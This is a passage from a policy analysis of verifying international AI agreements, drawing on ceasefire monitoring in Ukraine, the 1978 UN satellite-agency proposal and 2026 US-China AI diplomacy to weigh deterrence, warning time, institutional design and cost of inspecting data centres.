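Politics made this interpretation hard to change. Verjee and Sticher point out that the mission needed the approval of the participating states, including Russia, to survive. If it had regularly blamed Russia or the groups Russia backed, it would have risked being closed.

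Readers could often work out what the mission did not say. Its daily reports gave the location of a violation or the direction of fire. When it found a tank in the wrong place, it named the village, and everybody knew which side held it. In 2018 the mission published drone footage of trucks crossing between Russia and Ukraine at night on an unpaved road without a border post, and the footage got more than 350,000 views.

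Because the mission left readers to draw their own conclusions, governments could choose which violations to notice. Western states mostly condemned the Russian-backed groups, while Russia and its allies emphasised Ukrainian violations. Verjee and Sticher suggest that criticism from a violator's own supporters would have had more influence, but such criticism was rare. In December 2017, the mission also lost a channel for dealing with violations when Russian officers left the joint centre where they had worked with Ukrainian officers.

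Verjee's *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* identifies three reasons for the mission's limited effect: an ambiguous mandate, the lack of attribution and the failure to act on violations. The last may be the most important. UN observers in Georgia named Russia as the likely owner of the jet that shot down a drone, and Russia rejected the finding. Naming a violator is useful when it leads somebody to respond, or when the violator cares about its reputation.

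Hug later reached a similar conclusion in the book *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology*, which reviews the experience from 2014 to 2022. Kemp quotes Hug's warning that "more information does not automatically lead to greater compliance" unless the parties have agreed on attribution and follow-up.

### Did the sensors cause violence?

Verjee goes further and argues that the sensors contributed to new violations. Drawing on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors, and on research into how people resist surveillance, Verjee identifies four mechanisms.

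| Mechanism | How it could work in Ukraine | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors create a new class of cheaper violations | A soldier can shoot down a drone without killing anybody | Not against the mission's drones, though the soldier might have fired at something else |
| Parties test what the monitors can detect | A unit moves a weapon or fires to see whether the mission reports it | Perhaps, since a test looks much like any other violation |
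| Sensors devalue older methods | A commander dismisses a patrol's report because no camera recorded the incident | Perhaps, since commanders can dismiss patrols' reports without this excuse |
| Monitoring improves the parties' military skills | Troops practise jamming on the mission's drones | Probably in part, since they also had enemy drones to practise on |

Some evidence outside the interviews supports these ideas. The attacks on drones and cameras certainly happened. Giardullo and colleagues describe eastern Ukraine as a laboratory for Russian electronic warfare, and mention a concern that the parties were secretly watching the mission's video feeds. If they were, the mission was providing them with reconnaissance.

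The case for a large effect is weaker. The 11 shootings at drones in early December 2021 were equal to about 0.15 per cent of the ceasefire violations recorded in the same fortnight. That comparison does not capture testing or improved skills, which are the hardest effects to measure. Former monitors can describe how soldiers behaved around a camera, but they are less able to say what the soldiers' commanders intended or what would have happened without the camera. Violence collapsed in July 2020 while the sensors were still working, which suggests that the sensors were not a major cause of it.

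Verjee's evidence therefore shows that sensors can provoke some violations, but not that they increased violence overall. A stronger test would compare how violence changed after the mission installed cameras with how it changed in similar places without them. Even that would be difficult, because the mission put its cameras at trouble spots, where violence might have been rising or about to subside.

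### When detection deters

A simple condition explains much of what happened in Ukraine. Monitoring deters a party from cheating when:

probability of detection × cost if detected > gain from cheating

Suppose a party would gain 10 units by moving artillery forward. The table shows the expected penalty for different chances of detection and penalty sizes. Cheating is unattractive only where the expected penalty is above 10.

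| Chance of detection | No penalty | Penalty of 8 | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 2.4 | 6 | 12 |
| 60% | 0 | 4.8 | 12 | 24 |
| 95% | 0 | 7.6 | 19 | 38 |

Better detection does not deter cheating if there is no penalty or the penalty is smaller than the gain, because even a party certain to be caught would still profit. It matters when the penalty is larger than the gain, but not so large that a low chance of detection already deters cheating. For example, with a penalty of 20, raising the chance of detection from 30 to 60 per cent raises the expected penalty from 6 to 12, which makes a violation unprofitable if its gain is between those two figures.

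The cost also depends on what happens after detection. Someone has to establish who was responsible, and someone has to respond:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of a response × size of the penalty

A hypothetical mission detects 90 per cent of violations but can attribute only 10 per cent of those, and each attributed violation has a 50 per cent chance of drawing a response. If the penalty is 40 units, the expected penalty for a violation is only 1.8. A second mission detects just 50 per cent of violations, but it attributes 80 per cent of those, and 80 per cent of the attributed violations draw a response. The expected penalty is then 12.8, enough to deter the artillery move. The first mission would deter more violations by adding lawyers and diplomats to improve attribution and response than by adding drones to improve detection.

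In many ceasefires, the main penalty for a violation is probably that the other side will shoot back, which requires neither an outside power nor a monitor's report. Monitors may even prevent mistaken retaliation by showing that a shot was an accident.

The condition leaves out several things. A party acts on its own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be wrong, so it has a reason to test the monitors. A soldier who fires by mistake has not weighed the consequences. Some parties want the other side to see their violations as a show of resolve, so detection is part of what they gain. Verjee finds that monitoring gives them new ways to send such signals.

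### What monitoring could deter under an AI agreement

No AI agreement has yet provided evidence on deterrence, so any conclusion about AI is inferred from ceasefires. It helps to consider companies separately from governments. A company has to obey the law of the country where it operates, so a government that supported the agreement could penalize it heavily for a violation. Armies in a ceasefire rarely face such a dependable penalty.

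Suppose a company expects to gain $1 billion from a prohibited training run that takes a month in one hall. In the earlier inspection example, inspectors had a 10 per cent chance each month of visiting the hall where a violation was taking place. With those visits alone, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to deter the company. If tamper-resistant records raised the chance of detection to 90 per cent, a penalty of a little over $1.1 billion would be enough. Confiscating the hall's chips, worth $300 million in the earlier example, would not deter the company even if detection were certain, but losing its licence to operate any large data centre might.

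A government that ordered a prohibited training run would not fine itself, so other states would have to impose the penalty, for example by ending chip supplies or cutting off access to their data centres. They might hesitate if the violator was an ally or an important customer, much as governments in the Ukraine case criticised the other side's violations more readily than their own side's.

| Conduct | What monitoring could do |
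|---|---|
| A company exceeds the compute cap against its government's wishes | Deter it, if the penalty is larger than the gain |
| A company leaves a large hall off the register | Deter it, if searches from outside are likely to find the hall |
| A company skips a safety test | Deter it, if it must show records before release and loses sales without them |
| A government orders a prohibited run | Deter it only if other states are ready to impose a serious cost |
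| A government expects a decisive military advantage from the run | Probably only reveal it, since no likely penalty would outweigh the gain |
| A state has already decided to leave the agreement | Reveal it, and give the others some time to prepare |

Inspectors can deter a banned training run even if they would find it only after it ended. If operators cannot erase their records, a company may expect inspectors to find the run six months later, and the prospect of a penalty could be enough to keep the company from starting it. Late detection is much less useful against a government that thinks the finished model will protect it from any penalty.

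Monitoring may help as much by reassuring parties as by deterring them. If two states would both prefer to stay under the cap provided the other does, the main danger is that one wrongly suspects the other of exceeding it and does so in response. Monitoring can help prevent this even without agreed penalties, but frequent false alarms could make it more likely.

Verjee's mechanisms have plausible equivalents in data centres. An operator could interfere with a power meter and blame a fault, because this has milder consequences than openly refusing an inspection. It could run a small prohibited job to see whether it was detected. Governments might ignore a whistleblower because the meters showed nothing unusual. Engineers who learned how the detection software worked would get better at avoiding it. An agreement could reduce the first risk by treating repeated interference with a meter as a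 violation in its own right, with a penalty close to that for the conduct it might be hiding. If the penalty were much lighter, operators breaking the cap would interfere with the meter to hide the breach.

### Would a warning arrive in time?

The Ukraine mission's figures gave little warning of the full-scale invasion in February 2022. In mid-January, about a month earlier, the mission was recording 218 violations a day, fewer than half as many as in early December. The counts covered fighting along the existing front line, but much of the invading force had gathered in Russia and Belarus, where the mission did not work. An AI inspectorate that counted alerts at declared data centres could similarly miss preparations elsewhere.

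An accurate warning is useful only if there is time to respond. The hall of 10,000 chips in the compute-cap example passes 10^25 operations on its twenty-ninth day. The table compares two possible responses. The slow one uses timings from past cases. The finding takes five weeks, as it did after the drone incident in Georgia, and the decision waits for a commission that meets monthly, as in the Sinai. Both responses allow five days for an inspection, slightly longer than the 108 hours in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

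| Step | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| First alert after the run begins | 1 day | 14 days |
| Explanation from the operator | 1 day | 7 days |
| Inspection of the site | 5 days | 5 days |
| Finding on what happened | 3 days | 35 days |
| Decision and order to stop | 7 days | 30 days |
| Total | 17 days | 91 days |
| Operations completed | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

The fast response stops the run at 59 per cent of the cap. By the end of the slow response, the hall has performed three times the permitted amount of computation. Most of the difference comes from the time taken to reach a finding and a decision, so better sensors would not reduce it much. The parties could reduce it more by agreeing beforehand what evidence justifies a temporary halt, and by letting inspectors order one while the commission considers the case.

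At the largest sites, no response would be quick enough to keep a run under the cap once it had begun. If all 770,000 chips at a site the size of Colossus 2 worked on one run at the same assumed speed, they would reach 10^25 operations in about nine hours. The agreement would therefore have to require approval beforehand or limit the connections between chips so that such a run would need physical work that monitors would notice. A higher cap would allow more time. At that site, a run of 10^27 operations would take about 38 days, long enough for the fast response but not the slow one.

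A warning that came after the training run had finished might still be useful. Running many copies of a large model takes many chips, so other states could try to prevent its wide use by restricting the violator's access to computing. They would be less likely to control a single copy, which could run on a small number of chips at a site no inspector had seen.

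## Would the leading AI states accept an international verifier?

The leading AI states would probably not accept an international verifier yet. In November 2026 the American president opposed global rules on AI. China's president called for cooperation on safety but, as far as is publicly known, has not offered to let inspectors into Chinese data centres. The two governments have agreed on talks about AI risks, a channel for incidents and a few broad principles, none of which is known to involve inspections. The UN met similar reluctance in 1978, when most of its members supported an agency that would check arms agreements from space but neither superpower wanted it.

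### France's plan for a satellite agency

In May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to the UN's first special session on disarmament. Under his proposal, the parties to an arms agreement could ask the agency to help check compliance, and the Security Council could ask it to look into a crisis.

France planned three stages. At first the agency would only analyse images supplied by states with satellites. It would then build ground stations to receive data directly from those satellites, including civilian ones. Finally it would operate satellites of its own, which would make it less dependent on its suppliers.

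On 14 December 1978 the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, voted 121 to 0 to study the idea, with 18 abstentions. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) attributes the abstentions to the Soviet bloc and the United States.

A group of government experts gave its first conclusions the next year, in the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979). They thought a resolution of 3 to 5 metres would be enough to detect large weapons and facilities, and about 0.5 metres enough to identify most types of weapon. Satellites could not check some treaties, such as the ban on nuclear weapons on the sea bed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still need inspectors on the ground. The experts considered the gradual approach technically feasible and saw it as a way to control spending, but they left cost estimates to a later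 study.

### Why the superpowers objected

Thirty-eight governments sent the UN their views, and only the United States and Cuba opposed the agency. But some supporters doubted that it could work without the superpowers. Japan said the agency needed the agreement of states that could launch satellites. Canada thought it might be unrealistic to expect the most advanced states to reveal all their expertise, and Britain asked who would build and pay for the satellites.

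In its reply, printed in a United Nations report of the same title, the United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable in the foreseeable future". It argued that an agency run by consensus would soon be paralysed, and that many states would reject majority votes on national security. It also warned that members that had not joined a treaty might see sensitive data about those that had, and that interpreting the images would require secret intelligence the agency would not have. The agency would have to choose its satellites before anyone knew what future treaties would limit, and it might cost as much as the entire UN budget. The United States concluded that the parties to an agreement could best verify it themselves.

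The Soviet Union did not reply. In 1982 the General Assembly voted 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to report on practical arrangements for the agency. The Soviet Union voted against, and the United States abstained. The Soviet government objected that the agency would start monitoring without any disarmament to monitor, and that its legal status was unclear. When Dorn was writing in 1987, the General Assembly had not formally considered the proposal since 1983.

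Each superpower already had satellites, so the agency would have told it little new while letting other states see its forces. Some of the American objections apply to AI more than others, though the comparison below is an inference.

| American objection in 1979 | Equivalent for AI | How strong it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Members would deadlock or reject the votes | Disputes over which sites to inspect and what counts as a breach | As strong as before |
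| States outside a treaty might see the data | Leaked details of a data centre could help competitors | Stronger, though inspectors can restrict who sees the details |
| Interpreting images needs secret intelligence | Finding undeclared sites may need it, but counting declared chips does not | Weaker |
| The equipment might not suit future treaties | Monitoring devices might not suit the rules states eventually choose | About the same |
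| The cost might equal the UN budget | Inspectors are fairly cheap, but equipment for every data centre is not | Mixed |
| The parties can check for themselves | Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it computes | Much weaker |

The last row matters most. The United States could count Soviet missile silos from orbit without anyone's permission, but it cannot tell from orbit whether a Chinese data centre is training a prohibited model. An inspectorate could therefore give the leading AI states information they cannot get from their own satellites, which the satellite agency could not do for the superpowers, but each state would have to open its own data centres to inspection in return.

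Superpowers have also changed their minds about being monitored. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this a "bald espionage plot", and Soviet diplomats later condemned American reconnaissance satellites as well. They dropped that complaint in September 1963, when the Soviet Union apparently had satellites of its own. By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was offering to accept on-site inspection, and in 1988, according to a list by Dorn, the Soviet Union proposed an international monitoring and verification agency.

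### What UN members have agreed about verification

UN members have found it easier to agree on principles for verification than on who should carry it out. At the 1978 special session they declared by consensus that arms agreements should include checks that satisfy all the parties. They also agreed that the methods should depend on the purpose of the agreement, and should not discriminate between states or interfere unduly in their internal affairs.

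Ten years later the UN Disarmament Commission, a forum open to all UN members, developed these ideas into 16 principles, which the General Assembly endorsed. The first is that adequate and effective verification is essential to every arms limitation agreement. Such broad language would settle little in a dispute over AI. A government that refused to open a data centre could call the request undue interference, and the state requesting access could reply that verification was no longer adequate.

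The United Nations report of 1995 is more practical. Its authors were government experts from 16 countries, including China and Russia but not the United States, and they approved it unanimously. They affirmed the existing principles and added lessons from the UN's recent work in the field. Several of these would help the drafters of an AI agreement:

- Inspectors can usually give a high level of assurance about declared sites and a lower one about undeclared sites, so they should report the two separately.
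- Checks that are too ambitious at first may become acceptable as relations improve or better methods appear.
- Joint experiments and trial inspections can begin before anyone signs an agreement.
- The officials who will run the inspections should take part in the negotiations.
- Ordinary commercial equipment is often good enough.
- A neutral third party may be essential when hostility between the parties is high.

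The experts also compared treaty inspections with UN peace operations. Diplomats may spend years designing checks for a treaty, while peacekeepers often have to work out their methods after they arrive. An AI inspectorate would probably need some of both approaches. The treaty should give inspectors the right of entry, because a state is unlikely to grant it during a dispute, but their technical methods would have to change as the hardware does.

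The UN had played almost no direct part in verifying most arms treaties, and the experts expected that to continue. They suggested supporting roles for it, such as databases, training and a centre for analysing images. Any of these would be useful for verifying AI agreements, and the UN could offer them without a right to enter anyone's data centre.

### Where AI diplomacy stood in late 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a session due by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026),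 an article for the US think tank IST, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

In their statements, China called the talks an "AI Dialogue" and the United States called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. This ambiguity would be a problem for inspectors, who would need to know which systems the rules covered.

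An incident channel resembles the phone line between UN duty officers in Nicosia and each side's liaison officer, but without the UN's cameras. Each government decides what to report, and nobody checks whether the report is complete. A working channel could still prevent a misunderstanding and give officials on both sides some practice in discussing technical problems before they had to discuss violations.

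Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to work together on its risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This promise would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to know how a commander reached a decision.

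BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. That phrase could mean anything from a joint statement to enforceable limits. It is unclear whether the separate dialogue met in November as planned or the incident channel is working.

Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, at the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a more ambitious arrangement. He proposed a shared framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres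 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

This proposal is closer to the requirement to test models before release than to the other two model rules. The elements Guterres listed do not include a limit on computing or a register of data centres. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

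In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised shared development and help for poorer countries, but did not offer inspections of Chinese laboratories. The organisation could give China more influence over AI standards, but the United States would probably not accept it as a neutral inspector.

Leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September several top executives signed an agreement with Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation. A company that asks for a slower pace may still object to foreign inspectors, but its support for slowing down would make it easier for a government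 to accept limits.

### Four possible institutions

States could create a verifier in at least four ways. The table gives the most likely answers for each, based mainly on how existing institutions work.

| Institution | Who would pay | Who could block it | Whose consent it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A UN body under the Security Council | All UN members | Any of the Council's five permanent members | Each state it inspected, unless the Council imposed inspections |
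| A separate treaty organisation | Its members | No single state, but either AI leader could make it much less useful by staying out | Each member, which would consent by joining |
| An arrangement between the United States and China | The two governments | Either of them | Both governments, and any country hosting their companies' data centres |
| A group of states without leading AI laboratories | The group | Nobody outside the group, though the leading states could refuse to cooperate | Its own members, and companies that wanted to sell to them |

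A UN body under the Security Council would have the clearest authority, because the Council can impose sanctions. But the United States and China could each veto the body's creation, any sanctions, and any regular renewal of its mandate. They are also the two largest contributors to the UN budget, so either could put pressure on the inspectors by paying late.

Going through the General Assembly could avoid the veto, but the Assembly cannot oblige states to admit inspectors. It ran into this limit with the first plan for controlling nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control all atomic energy, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned first and, in 1947, suggested an inspection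 body under the Security Council, where it had a veto. The General Assembly approved the American plan without Soviet agreement, but the plan was never carried out.

AI negotiators would face the same timing problem. A leading state would not want to stop large training runs before inspections began, and its rival might not admit inspectors until the runs had stopped. The two sides could begin with a trial period in which inspectors counted chips and tested their equipment but neither side had to cut back its training. Both would then accept the limits on the same day.

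**A separate treaty organisation** could start without the Security Council's permission. Its members would share the costs and elect a governing council. The drafters would have to decide whether the treaty could take effect without the United States and China. Requiring both to ratify would in effect give each a veto, but without that requirement, inspectors might begin work in dozens of countries with few large training runs to check.

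The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, began in 1957 without the control over atomic energy that the United States had proposed in 1946. It started checking compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the treaty came into force in 1970. The Soviet Union opposed the agency at first but came to support it strongly. The inspections that the treaty requires apply only to states without nuclear weapons, so the leading nuclear powers accepted an inspectorate mainly for other countries. An AI verifier that exempted the leading AI states in the same way would miss the largest training runs.

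The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a better precedent than UN ceasefire monitoring, because the United States, Russia and China are all subject to the same rules as its other members. But they had all agreed to give up chemical weapons entirely, so inspections did not threaten a capability they were entitled to keep. AI inspectors would examine an industry that those states hope to lead.

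**An arrangement between the United States and China** would need the fewest signatures and could grow out of their current dialogue. It would cover the two most important countries, but not all of their companies' computing. If an American company used a data centre in a third country, inspectors would need that country's permission to enter it. An agreement that ignored such sites would encourage companies to move work to them. Other governments would also have to trust two rivals to report honestly on each other.

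A group of states without leading AI laboratories could begin work on a verifier without asking either leading AI power. There is some precedent from the 1980s, when European officials discussed a regional satellite agency, and Sweden and India worked on a plan for neutral countries to verify arms agreements. Inga Thorsson, the Swedish official responsible for disarmament, said that smaller nations could not let the superpowers keep a monopoly on observation satellites.

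Such a group could inspect data centres on its own territory, publish satellite estimates of those elsewhere, and make testing a condition of sale. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said buyers should be able to cut off an AI model in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before gaining access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders support the call.

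Conditions on market access could help enforce the testing rule, because a company would have to show its records before selling a model. They would be much less effective for the compute cap, since a laboratory could train a model that exceeds the cap and use it only in its own country. A country with a small market might lose access to useful products if it demanded too much. A large group of countries would have more bargaining power, as long as its members did not make separate deals.

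### What a verifier would cost

The inspectors themselves would not be expensive. At the top of the pay range for existing inspectorates, the 42 inspectors in the earlier example would cost about $5.5 million a year. Adding the ten specialists suggested earlier would bring the total to between $10.5 million and $35.5 million. Even 2,250 inspectors living beside 75 large data centres would cost about $290 million a year in salaries, slightly less than the chips in one 10,000-chip hall.

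Monitoring equipment could cost far more. If the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips cost $30,000 each, they would be worth about $606 billion. Monitoring equipment would cost about $6 billion at 1 per cent of that value, and about $61 billion at 10 per cent, the limit in Cankaya's design. A first agreement could cost much less by covering only the largest sites.

If operators paid for their own equipment, most of the bill would fall on countries with many chips. Those countries could reasonably object that everyone would benefit from the assurance, but their companies would earn most of the profits from AI, and a state with no data centres has little reason to pay for equipment in other countries. As a compromise, operators could buy the equipment while all members paid for the inspectors in proportion to national income. The 1995 experts found little evidence that separate national inspections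 cost less than a shared body.

### Why a leader might refuse

A state that leads in AI has several reasons to refuse monitoring. It has the most valuable secrets to lose, and a limit restricts it more than its rivals. For example, if the leader could carry out a training run of 10^28 operations and its nearest rival could manage 10^27, a cap of 10^26 would cut the leader's largest run by a factor of 100 and the rival's by a factor of 10. The leader may also expect its advantage to grow if nobody slows down.

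Some of these objections are to the limit itself rather than to the inspectors. A government that does not want a compute cap will refuse to let anyone check one, however good the safeguards are. Trump's opposition in Shenzhen to global rules was an objection of this kind. Better verification technology would not by itself change that position, but it would remove the argument that a rival could cheat undetected.

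The question is different for a leader that would accept a cap if it could be confident that its rival was complying. Inspections are then worth having when:

fall in the chance of secret cheating × harm from that cheating > cost of the secrets exposed

Suppose the leader thinks its rival has a 40 per cent chance of secretly breaking the cap without inspections and a 10 per cent chance with them. If secret cheating would do the leader 100 units of harm, inspections reduce its expected harm by 30 units. It should accept them if they would expose secrets worth 20 units, and refuse if the secrets are worth 40. Methods that hide a model's weights from inspectors could therefore determine whether a government signs, as well as protect companies.

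One good reply to the argument that a leader gains little is that it would learn about its rivals. Former US officials say that AI safety talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Inspections would provide much better information than talks. However, China would also learn about American laboratories, and the side that was ahead would probably reveal more.

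A lead may also disappear. In 1946 the United States could negotiate as the only nuclear power, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. A state that leads in AI may have to accept worse terms if it waits until its rival catches up. This argument will not persuade a government that expects its lead to become decisive, and nobody can show in advance that that government is wrong.

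The strongest reason for a leading state to accept monitoring is that it may want to slow its own AI development. If its companies warn that their systems are becoming hard to control, it has a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do. But it will hesitate if a pause would let a rival overtake it. Inspections would let it slow down without relying on the rival's promise to do the same, so a leading state worried about its own technology could gain more from them than anyone else.

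Austria made a related argument to the superpowers in 1979, warning that a government relying only on its own intelligence might misread its adversary in a crisis and start a war by mistake. An independent source could correct the error, just as AI inspectors could clear a state wrongly suspected of exceeding the compute cap.

China would have different reasons to refuse. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the two countries had still not resolved their disputes over those controls after the Shenzhen summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). American officials could use a full list of China's chips to see which controls were working and which suppliers were getting around them. Khrushchev had a similar fear in 1955, when he said American inspectors would look for the Soviet Union's vulnerable places.

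The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use inspection data to enforce export controls, although China would have trouble proving that American officials had kept the promise. Inspectors could also report the total computing power at each site without publishing serial numbers or suppliers. That would hide some of the supply chain but make it harder to find chips missing from the register. China might instead ask for looser export controls in exchange for admitting inspectors, which would give it a clear benefit but reduce the American lead.

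A trial would be easier to accept than a permanent inspectorate. Each country could let a joint team with a neutral leader into one commercial data hall that contains no military work or unreleased models. The team would count the chips, install a power meter and try to check a few declared computing jobs. Neither government would have to accept a limit on training, and either could stop after the trial. The trial would give the two countries a tested procedure to negotiate over, though it would not show how they would behave when they had something to hide.
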